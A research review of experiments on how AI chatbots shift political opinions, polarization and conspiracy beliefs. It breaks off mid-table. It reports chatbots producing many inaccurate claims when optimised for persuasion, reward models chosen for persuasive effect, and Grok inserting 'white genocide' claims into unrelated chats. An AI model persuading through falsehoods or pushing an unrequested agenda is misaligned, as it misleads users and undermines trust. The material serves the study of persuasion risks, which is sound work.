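# How AI chatbots shape what people believe, value and do: the evidence and its use in ethical guidance

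## Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour, and how influence on them is measured

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Millions of people now use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. People ask them about politics, health and their own relationships, and researchers want to know whether the answers change the people who read them. Psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied this, mostly with concepts and methods from older research on propaganda, advertising and election campaigns. Their results can look contradictory, partly because the studies measured different things.

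A belief is what a person takes to be true, with varying confidence. In *Attitudes*, Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2005) treat a belief as a judgment of how likely it is that an object has some attribute. For example, someone may believe that a congestion charge would reduce a city's traffic. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a policy, person, group or thing, such as being for or against the charge. Behaviour is what people do, such as voting for the charge in a referendum. Psychologists also use the term "values" for attitudes towards abstract things, such as equality. Outside evidence can settle whether some beliefs are true, such as the belief that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, but it rarely settles whether an attitude is correct.

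A change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour need not change the other two. Someone may learn from a chatbot that the charge does cut traffic and still oppose it because they object to its cost to poorer drivers. An experiment in *When Information Affects Attitudes* supports this explanation. The researchers used a language model to identify a belief that each participant considered central to a deeply held attitude. They then randomly assigned participants to receive a counterargument to that belief, a counterargument to a relevant belief they had not mentioned, or a placebo. Both kinds of counterargument weakened the belief they targeted for at least a week. But attitudes changed more, and for longer, when the counterargument targeted the belief that participants considered central.

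A change in attitude also cannot be assumed to change behaviour. Albarracin and Shavitt (2018), in *Attitudes and Attitude Change*, point out that liking a candidate does not guarantee a vote, and for that reason psychologists no longer include action in the definition of an attitude. Festinger (1964), in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, gave an early example. Interviewers asked mothers of babies when toilet training should begin, and later had a randomly chosen half of them read a pamphlet that argued for waiting until 24 months. Among the mothers who had begun training by the end of the study, those who read the pamphlet immediately favoured starting 2.3 months later than before, and six months on they still favoured starting 1.6 months later. They actually started 1.2 months later than the age they had first favoured, compared with 2.0 months later for the mothers who never saw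 the pamphlet. There were only 34 mothers in each group, and Festinger found only three studies on the question, so the result is a reason for caution more than evidence of a general law.

### How a chatbot comes to favour a view

When researchers say that a chatbot favours a view, they mean that its answers lean that way. The lean can start in the training text, which contains some opinions more often than others. It can also come from post-training, the later training that shapes how the finished model behaves. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers commonly use this stage to push a model towards answers that people prefer, and the model may also pick up the tastes of the people who judge the answers. Whoever runs the chatbot can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see. The user's wording can also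 tilt the answer: a question about why the congestion charge is a bad idea is likely to get reasons on one side only. Some leans are accidental and some are deliberate, and it can be hard to tell which from the outside. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode to illustrate a common fear that a company could steer its users by changing a system prompt or a training procedure.

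### Theories of how people change their minds

Much of the psychology behind the chatbot studies goes back to a distinction between careful and superficial thinking. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) describe a central route to a changed attitude, in which people scrutinise the arguments, and a peripheral route, in which they rely on a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert speaker. Which route someone takes depends on motivation and ability, including whether the topic matters to them, how much they already know and whether something is distracting them. Petty and Cacioppo expect attitudes changed by the central route to last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better.

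Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the idea with 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording in favour of a compulsory final examination. Half believed the university might introduce it the following year, and half believed it would come in ten years, after they had left. The recording offered either statistics and other strong evidence or mostly quotations and anecdotes. The experimenters attributed it either to a high-school class or to a national commission under a Princeton professor. The quality of the arguments made more difference to the students who might have to sit the examination, while the supposed expertise of the source mattered more to the others.

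Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern by varying how likable the communicator was and how many arguments the message contained. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener can notice that there are many arguments without thinking about any of them. This objection seems to apply even more to chatbots, which can produce a dozen points in seconds. A long answer may persuade because the reader weighs its arguments or because its length makes it seem well informed, and researchers can't tell which from a change in attitude alone.

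Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single process instead of two routes, in which listeners treat a speaker's expertise as one more piece of evidence. Chatbots offer a new way to test the two-route theory, because a conversation should make people engage with an argument more than a page of text does. Argyle et al. (2025) compared four AI-written persuasion strategies in two online experiments, and all four changed attitudes. But the personalised messages and interactive chats did no better than a single generic message, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). Careful thought may matter less than the theory implies, or the chats may not have made people think any harder.

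Research on source credibility owes a great deal to Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist. Hovland and Weiss (1951) compared how messages from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources affected people's opinions over time. People discounted the untrustworthy sources at first, but less so later. The proposed explanation for this "sleeper effect" is that people remember the content of a message after they stop connecting it with the source they distrusted. If so, an experiment that measures opinions straight after a conversation could understate the influence of a chatbot that people distrust, although the usual worry is that the measured effects will fade.

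People may respond to a chatbot as a source in much the way they respond to a person. In the 1990s the communication researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers have no feelings. In one experiment, participants rated a computer's performance more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on another. Today's chatbots have far more features that people can respond to socially, and Mitchell and colleagues single out their capacity to personalise answers, retain information about a user and lead people to see them as human.

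People are open to social influence for more than one reason. *Attitude change* (Wood, 2000) reviews the traditional contrast between informational motives, where people take what others tell them as evidence, and normative motives, where they adjust to what others expect. Researchers used to assume that informational motives produce lasting private change. Most worries about chatbots concern information, but if users also care about a chatbot's apparent approval, its agreement could affect them without any argument.

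Sociologists began by observing that people seldom encounter a message alone. Paul Lazarsfeld and co-workers followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign, and came to think that much of the content of newspapers and radio reached people through acquaintances who paid closer attention to politics. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld later developed this into a general account of personal influence. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, caution that some generalisations from such work belong to a time before television, when the vast majority of American voters identified strongly with a party. But the point about acquaintances still applies to chatbots. A person who hears an argument from a chatbot may pass it on to friends, or may drop it after they make fun of it, and an experiment that ends when the conversation does doesn't measure either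 outcome.

Communication researchers also split persuasion into two steps, exposure and acceptance, because a person has to receive a message before being persuaded by it. The psychologist William McGuire based a formal model on this split in the late 1960s. In its simplest form, the average effect on a population is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average effect on those who do. For example, if a chatbot's argument shifts its readers' views by an average of 5 points on a 100-point scale, but only one user in twenty raises the topic, the average shift across all users is a quarter of a point.

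The two steps can also work against each other. Velez and colleagues note that the people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and such people tend to have the firmest views. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of exposure, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The paper still concludes that traditional methods are much easier to scale up, because a campaign has no easy way to get large numbers of voters to talk to its chatbot.

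### How researchers measure a change

Even before their first conversation, people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot differ from people who do not. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets which treatment, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. The control group, which does not get the treatment under test, shows what would have happened without it. In Festinger's example, mothers in general started toilet training later than they had planned, so without a control group the pamphlet would have seemed to cause a delay of 1.2 months. In chatbot studies, the control group often talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, so that any difference between the groups reflects what the chatbot said rather than the experience of chatting.

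Most of these are survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to different messages or conversations inside a questionnaire. Field experiments also use random assignment, but under conditions close to everyday life. In both, the outcome is usually an answer on a rating scale. This is a reasonable way to measure attitudes, but Albarracin and colleagues explain that people sometimes retrieve an attitude from memory and sometimes form one on the spot from whatever is in mind. An answer given a minute after a conversation may therefore partly reflect what was just said, so careful studies ask again after days or weeks. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that participants who know researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently from ordinary users.

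A study is preregistered if the researchers publicly recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Someone who runs twenty tests on pure noise can expect about one to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Preregistration lets readers distinguish a planned test from one thought of afterwards, but it does not correct for a poor question or an unusual sample.

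Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. In an invented example, people rate their support for the congestion charge from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and an SD of 25. After a conversation, the average rises to 55, a change of 5/25 = 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve), the share of people above the midpoint rises from 50% to about 58%. If the answers had varied less, with an SD of 10, the same 5 points would be 0.5 SD and the share would rise to about 69%. The same change in the average could result from everyone shifting by 5 points or from one person in ten shifting by 50.

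As a benchmark, Albarracin and Shavitt put the typical attitude change from a message or intervention at around 0.22 SD, which they call small. Converting attitude changes into votes takes more care than the invented case suggests. In a survey experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD and support for a hypothetical ballot proposal by 21 percentage points. The bell curve would give at most 14 points, but real answers on a five-point scale do not follow that curve, and many people may be one step away from a "yes". The researchers also added the ballot calculation afterwards.

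### Why experiments and surveys disagreed

By the 1950s, experiments and surveys on persuasion had produced conflicting results. Experimenters who showed people a film or gave them a lecture often found substantial changes of opinion. Survey researchers, who asked people what they had read and heard and what they thought, found that the mass media had affected few of them. Hovland, an experimenter, examined this conflict in a 1959 article in *American Psychologist*, "Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change".

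Hovland argued that the results only appeared to contradict each other, because the two methods captured different situations. In an experiment, everybody in the treatment group gets the message, including people who would never have looked for it. Outside the laboratory, people tend to choose messages they already agree with, which leaves little to change. Experimenters usually measured opinions soon after the message, while survey researchers often measured them much later. Experimenters also needed issues on which opinions could move, whereas survey researchers tended to ask about matters of public importance on which people had settled views. Finally, survey respondents had received the message at home and could talk it over with family and friends.

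Later psychologists have added technical reasons. Albarracin and Shavitt mention that laboratories control distraction better and reduce random error. Less random error means a smaller standard deviation, so the same change in points counts as a larger effect.

Research on chatbots has reproduced the old disagreement between methods. The clearest example is the trial by Velez and colleagues, in which eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes about a tenth as much as one open conversation. Hovland did not conclude that one method was right and the other wrong. An experiment can establish how a conversation affects the person who has it, while surveys and records of ordinary use are better at showing who has such conversations and how often. An effect size means little unless we know whether it came from an experiment or from ordinary use, so the evidence on chatbots is best read method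 by method.

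## Experiments in which chatbots argue about politics

Most of what researchers know about chatbots and political opinion comes from survey experiments that follow one pattern. A participant states their opinion, talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and states their opinion again. The researchers compare these participants with a control group that had a neutral conversation or none. Some teams contact everyone again weeks or months later.

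Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design on an unusually large scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. *Science* published the final version of the paper in December 2025.

### The standard design

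Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They passed a short writing test and read a consent form explaining that they might talk with an AI model. The survey software then picked an issue at random and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with statements on one side of it. They also explained their view in their own words. Participants were then randomly assigned either to talk with a chatbot instructed to win them over to that side or to join a control group that had no such conversation. Conversations had a minimum of two turns and a maximum of ten. Immediately afterwards, participants answered the opinion questions again.

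The effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's. If the treatment group averages 59 and the control group 50, the conversation moved opinion by 9 points. The earlier rating makes this estimate more precise, because much of the difference between people's final ratings comes from their initial views. It also lets researchers look separately at people who disagreed at the start.

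The average effect in these experiments was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but on average they continued for seven turns and nine minutes.

### Written messages and conversations

Earlier experiments mostly tested written messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from late 2022 in which 4,829 Americans read either a neutral text or a persuasive one. The persuasive messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban, an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax by about 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale. Messages written by ordinary people had about the same effect. They raised support for the smoking ban by 3.4 points, compared with 3.6 for the models' messages, and for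 the assault weapons ban by 2.4 points, compared with 1.8. In the only experiment where participants were asked who had written the message, about 94% of those who read an AI-written one thought a human had written it. Readers rated the writer of an AI message as better informed, more logical and less angry than the writer of a human one.

Talking with a chatbot seems to persuade people more than reading a text does. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking with it. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading its message, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear advantage for interactive chats over a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments were much larger, which counts in their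 favour. But a seven-turn conversation contains far more text than a 200-word message, so the advantage could come mostly from the amount of argument rather than the back-and-forth.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Larger models were more persuasive on average. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computation used to train a model, and each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. The link was clear among open models, which outsiders can download and modify, that the team had given the same conversational training. The team found no reliable link among models that companies had post-trained by their own undisclosed methods. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3, although both of those are probably much larger.

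The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also beat the August 2024 version, which was about the same size, by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The team estimated that making a model 100 times larger than the biggest of the time would add only 3.2 points, so an ordinary product update can matter more than a huge increase in size.

The team also tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no detectable difference. The second method used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the open models' effect by 2.3 points. It raised the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9,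 level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The companies' own models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. So a group with modest resources could build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading company's model from the previous year.

The chatbots' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. The most basic told it to be as persuasive as it could, and most of the others came from research on persuasion. One used moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values. Another used deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before making any argument. Both did worse than the basic prompt. The best prompt told the chatbot to offer plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinion by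 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3.

The team therefore counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for about 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among the companies' models.

It's less clear that the claims themselves are what persuade people. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change the tone, structure and length of a chatbot's replies. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was strong, at 0.76, but with only eight prompts the uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) then tested the same information prompt on American issues in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments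 with 19,145 participants and seven models. In the first experiment, the prompt didn't increase persuasion overall. It made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 to 13 percentage points.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared chatbots with human persuaders. They limited some of their chatbots to the message length and writing speed of a person. Unrestricted chatbots replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while restricted ones took about 92 seconds and wrote 55. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 and reduced the chatbots' effect on opinion by 4.2 points. Participants also rated the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower each, and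 their sense of being understood about 7 points lower.

The restriction changed speed, length and content together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the claims. When the researchers entered the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. They offer three possible reasons: each claim may persuade a little, more claims may make it more likely that one of them convinces a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The third reason corresponds to the peripheral route in the two-route theory.

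### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 checkable claims from the study's conversations on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. All of those messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable for claims made by other models.

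Several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the two experiments that used it. The March 2025 GPT-4o was much more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing replies with a reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

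The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be the most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They contained 22 claims on average, and about 30% of those claims were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

Falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people. When the team told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion in any of the experiments once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, co-author David Rand explains the false claims more simply, saying that a chatbot that has to produce a great many facts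 will eventually run out of good ones.

If that is right, the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is common with current methods but not inevitable. In the same experiments, among the open models with identical training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitating successful conversations also raised accuracy by nearly 5 points without reducing persuasion. A developer could presumably select replies for accuracy as well as persuasiveness, though nobody in these experiments tried it.

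Readers are unlikely to catch many inaccurate claims. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

### Personal data

The British experiments tested three ways of using personal data to tailor a chatbot's arguments to each individual, which many people fear chatbots will do. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that this personalization added 0.4 points across all the methods, and no more than 1 in any case. In the first method, the chatbot received the participant's initial rating and written explanation. The other two also used details such as age, gender, education, ideology and party to train the chatbot or the reward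 model.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, which Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, gave a more alarming impression. They had 900 participants debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents demographic information about the participant. When GPT-4 with this information and human opponents differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the information, it had no statistically reliable advantage.

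These results can be reconciled because they rest on different comparisons. The main figure from Salvi and colleagues compares a personalized chatbot with a human, whereas the British figure compares a personalized chatbot with an unpersonalized one. Finding a reliable advantage in one condition and an unreliable one in another does not show that the two conditions differ, especially with a few hundred people in each. The larger experiments are better evidence of how much personal data itself adds to persuasion, and Argyle and colleagues' result for tailored messages agrees with them.

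The experiments measured only the benefit of giving a chatbot extra information about the participant in advance, because even an unpersonalized chatbot could read what the participant wrote and respond to it. There was also little of this information compared with what a company may hold about someone who has used its chatbot for years.

### Experiments during elections

Presidential candidates are a harder test of chatbot persuasion than most policies, because voters have usually heard a lot about them already. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers recruited 2,306 citizens for the American experiment, asked how likely they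 were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and randomly matched them with a chatbot that promoted one of the two. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

The American effects were modest. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), an account from Cornell University, reports that chatbots that focused on policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, on a 100-point scale. Smithsonian Magazine also reports a larger shift among Trump's supporters, but puts the shift among Harris's supporters at more than two points. Science News instead reports the larger shift among Harris's supporters. Chatbots that promoted the participant's own candidate made little difference to preferences.

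In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. One plausible reason the effect was smaller in the United States is that few Americans were still undecided about Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that effects also reached double digits in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This is consistent with that explanation, since many voters had probably thought little about the measure.

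Facts were important here as well. Vargiu and Nai report that conversations about policy persuaded more than conversations about personality, and that supplying factual information was among the strongest of 27 strategies at predicting success. Waldron notes that the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. This is stronger evidence than a count of claims because the researchers changed the chatbots' instructions. However, a chatbot that has to avoid facts may argue badly in other ways too.

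In all three countries, the chatbots that promoted right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts. Waldron reports that Gordon Pennycook, one of the senior authors, compared this to the repeated finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information than those on the left. The models may have learned the pattern from their training text, but the experiments did not test where it came from.

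### Chatbots compared with human persuaders

Waldron describes the shift among Trump voters as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in studies of the 2016 and 2020 elections. Chen and colleagues object to such comparisons because participants and settings differ between studies. A fair comparison has to test both forms of persuasion in the same experiment.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* describes an early experiment on three issues in which participants either talked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot and the advertisements were about equally persuasive.

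Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined that study with six others, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates in total. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between the AI's effect and the human's in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. The average was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

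That average is consistent with the large effects in the British experiments. It compares chatbots with human persuaders, whereas the British experiments compared persuasion with no persuasion. If a chatbot and a person each move opinion by 9 points, the difference recorded in the meta-analysis is zero. In Bai and colleagues' study, for example, which is one of the seven, AI and human messages were both persuasive, and about equally so.

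The average also combines very different cases. Seven of the 12 estimates concern single written messages, and in five of those GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote the messages. Nearly half the participants come from the comparison with campaign advertisements. Two estimates are based on how effective people thought a message was, not on whether it changed their minds. By the usual statistical measure, about three-quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues could explain most of it with the AI model, the format and the subject taken together, but a statistical model with that many variables can easily fit 12 data points, and none of the three was significant alone. The search ended in May 2025, so the average provides little evidence about newer AI models.

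Newer models have done better. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared four of them with an advertisement in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition. The chatbots raised the share of people in support by an average of 20 percentage points, and the advertisement by about 14. On the minimum wage, the corresponding figures were 14 and 6 points, but this comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advertisement blank and the researchers had to adapt an estimate from the earlier study. All these figures are changes in the share of people on one side of an issue, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale.

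Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least across both of Chen and colleagues' experiments. They conclude that general progress in AI has made chatbots substantially more persuasive. They may well be right, but the chatbot wrote over 600 words in a typical conversation in the first experiment, far more than anyone can say in a minute of video. This difference hardly matters to a campaign that wants to know which tool changes more minds per person reached, but it does matter when asking whether a machine argues better than a human.

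The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer to answering that question, because its human persuaders also held typed conversations on the same issues, with cash prizes for the most persuasive. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

| Who argued | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | None | 4.7 |
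| 19 professional canvassers | Issues one week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Three weeks' notice and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | Prompt to provide information | About 12.9 |

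The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote more and made more claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who had opposed the stance at the start, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of humans.

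The chatbots beat the coached debaters except when restricted to human length and speed, in which case the two tied almost exactly. The models' advantage therefore seems to come more from how much they can say in the time available than from skill at choosing words. This advantage applies to typed conversation, and the study does not show who would do better on a doorstep, where a canvasser can speak much faster than anyone types and can read the other person's face.

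### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained one month after the first British experiment. Vargiu and Nai put the remaining share at about a third for the American election experiment.

The 2026 study followed people for longer, with 2,782 participants rating the issues again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The effect of the AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

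These follow-ups help address an old worry about survey experiments, that participants guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects which persist for months are hard to explain this way. That is a reasonable argument for the 1.9 points, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared. Some of those were probably real changes that faded, and some may have been politeness or a passing impression, but the experiments can't show how much each contributed.

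### Using chatbots to reduce polarization

Researchers have also asked whether political conversations with a chatbot could reduce polarization, of which political scientists distinguish several kinds. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Perceived issue polarization is how far apart people believe the parties' positions are.

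Kim, Seckin and colleagues (*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 2026) suspected that talking with a political opponent does little to reduce polarization if the opponent says what people expect. In September 2025 they asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to pick a political issue that mattered to them and describe their position. Each participant then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly varied both the party the chatbot claimed to support and whether it agreed with the participant. This is hard to do with human partners, because people from the other party usually disagree.

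The baseline was a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them. Relative to this baseline, a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points, or about 11% of its initial level, mainly because participants felt warmer towards the other side. It also reduced perceived issue polarization by 9.6 points. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them reduced affective polarization by 3.1 points, but mainly by making participants feel less warm towards their own party, and it is debatable whether that is an improvement.

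Unlike in the persuasion experiments, participants' feelings about a party changed but their own positions on the issues did not. They found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, so they might not choose to repeat them. At least four weeks later, the only remaining effect was that people who had talked with someone from their own party who disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from that party on the issue.

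### What paid participants and assigned topics leave unknown

Everyone in these studies agreed to take part, most of them for money. In the British experiments they had also passed a writing test, which probably removed some of the people least willing to read and write about politics. Participants then gave a chatbot several minutes of attention with few distractions. The results cannot show how people who would never sign up would respond. In the 2026 study, the AI beat human persuaders in nearly every subgroup that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, including political and demographic groups, but all of those subgroups consisted of volunteers.

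The choice of topics may also inflate the effects. For their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate initial support, so that opinion had room to move in either direction. Hovland gave the choice of such issues in 1959 as one reason why experiments find larger effects than surveys. Most participants had probably never thought of asking a chatbot about the issue they were assigned. Kim and colleagues let people choose an issue they cared about and found no shift in their positions, although the chatbots held short, civil conversations and the study was not designed to maximise persuasion.

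Participants also heard only one side. During an election campaign, someone who hears a case for one candidate will probably soon hear the case against that candidate from an advertisement, a relative or another chatbot. None of these experiments measured how much of a chatbot's effect remains after people hear a good reply from the other side.

Participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, points out in Science News that influence in daily life could be much harder to notice. Someone might ask a chatbot for dinner ideas and learn that one of the dishes is a candidate's favourite. The findings about facts and evidence may not apply to such a remark, because it contains hardly any argument. It would also reach people who never meant to talk about politics.

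## Experiments on false beliefs and moral judgments

A shift in political opinion doesn't show whether a chatbot left people better or worse informed. Conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful plotters, allow a clearer test because there is strong evidence against many popular ones, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings.

Many psychologists have thought conspiracy beliefs almost immune to evidence. On one influential account, a conspiracy theory meets a need, such as certainty or control, which gives believers a motive to ignore contrary evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested that the usual counterarguments might be too general. Believers often know a lot of supposed evidence for their theory, and different believers rely on different parts of it, but a chatbot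 can respond to each person's own reasons.

### The original conspiracy experiments

Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only participants who gave a rating of at least 50. The model then received the participant's reasons and rating, along with instructions to talk the participant out of the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

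The conversations reduced belief by about 20%. Compared with the control group, the drop was 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. Belief also fell for theories about COVID-19 and the 2020 US election. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their worldview.

The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. By contrast, only about 40% of GPT-4o's effect in the first British political experiment remained after one month. One possible reason, which the experiments did not test, is that people keep hearing political arguments from both sides, whereas someone who learns that a horizontal rod held out the flag on the Moon may never hear a counterargument.

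In 2026 *Science*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the screening criteria were applied inconsistently in the article and the published analysis, and that an error in the merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190. The reduction is still about 20% and still lasts two months, but the more exact figures above come from the uncorrected article. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students independently reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

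The method also works on beliefs closely tied to a political party. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The conversations reduced their confidence in those claims more than a bare statement that the claim was incorrect did. Tailoring the arguments to participants' values worked about as well as tailoring them to their information.

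### Which ingredients matter

The chatbot in the original experiments was polite, fluent and apparently neutral, wrote at length and replied to objections. Any of these features might explain its success. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed them one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American believers. The first used GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average drop in belief (points) |
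|---|---|---|
| First | Original method | 10.9 |
| First | Participants learn beforehand that the chatbot will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
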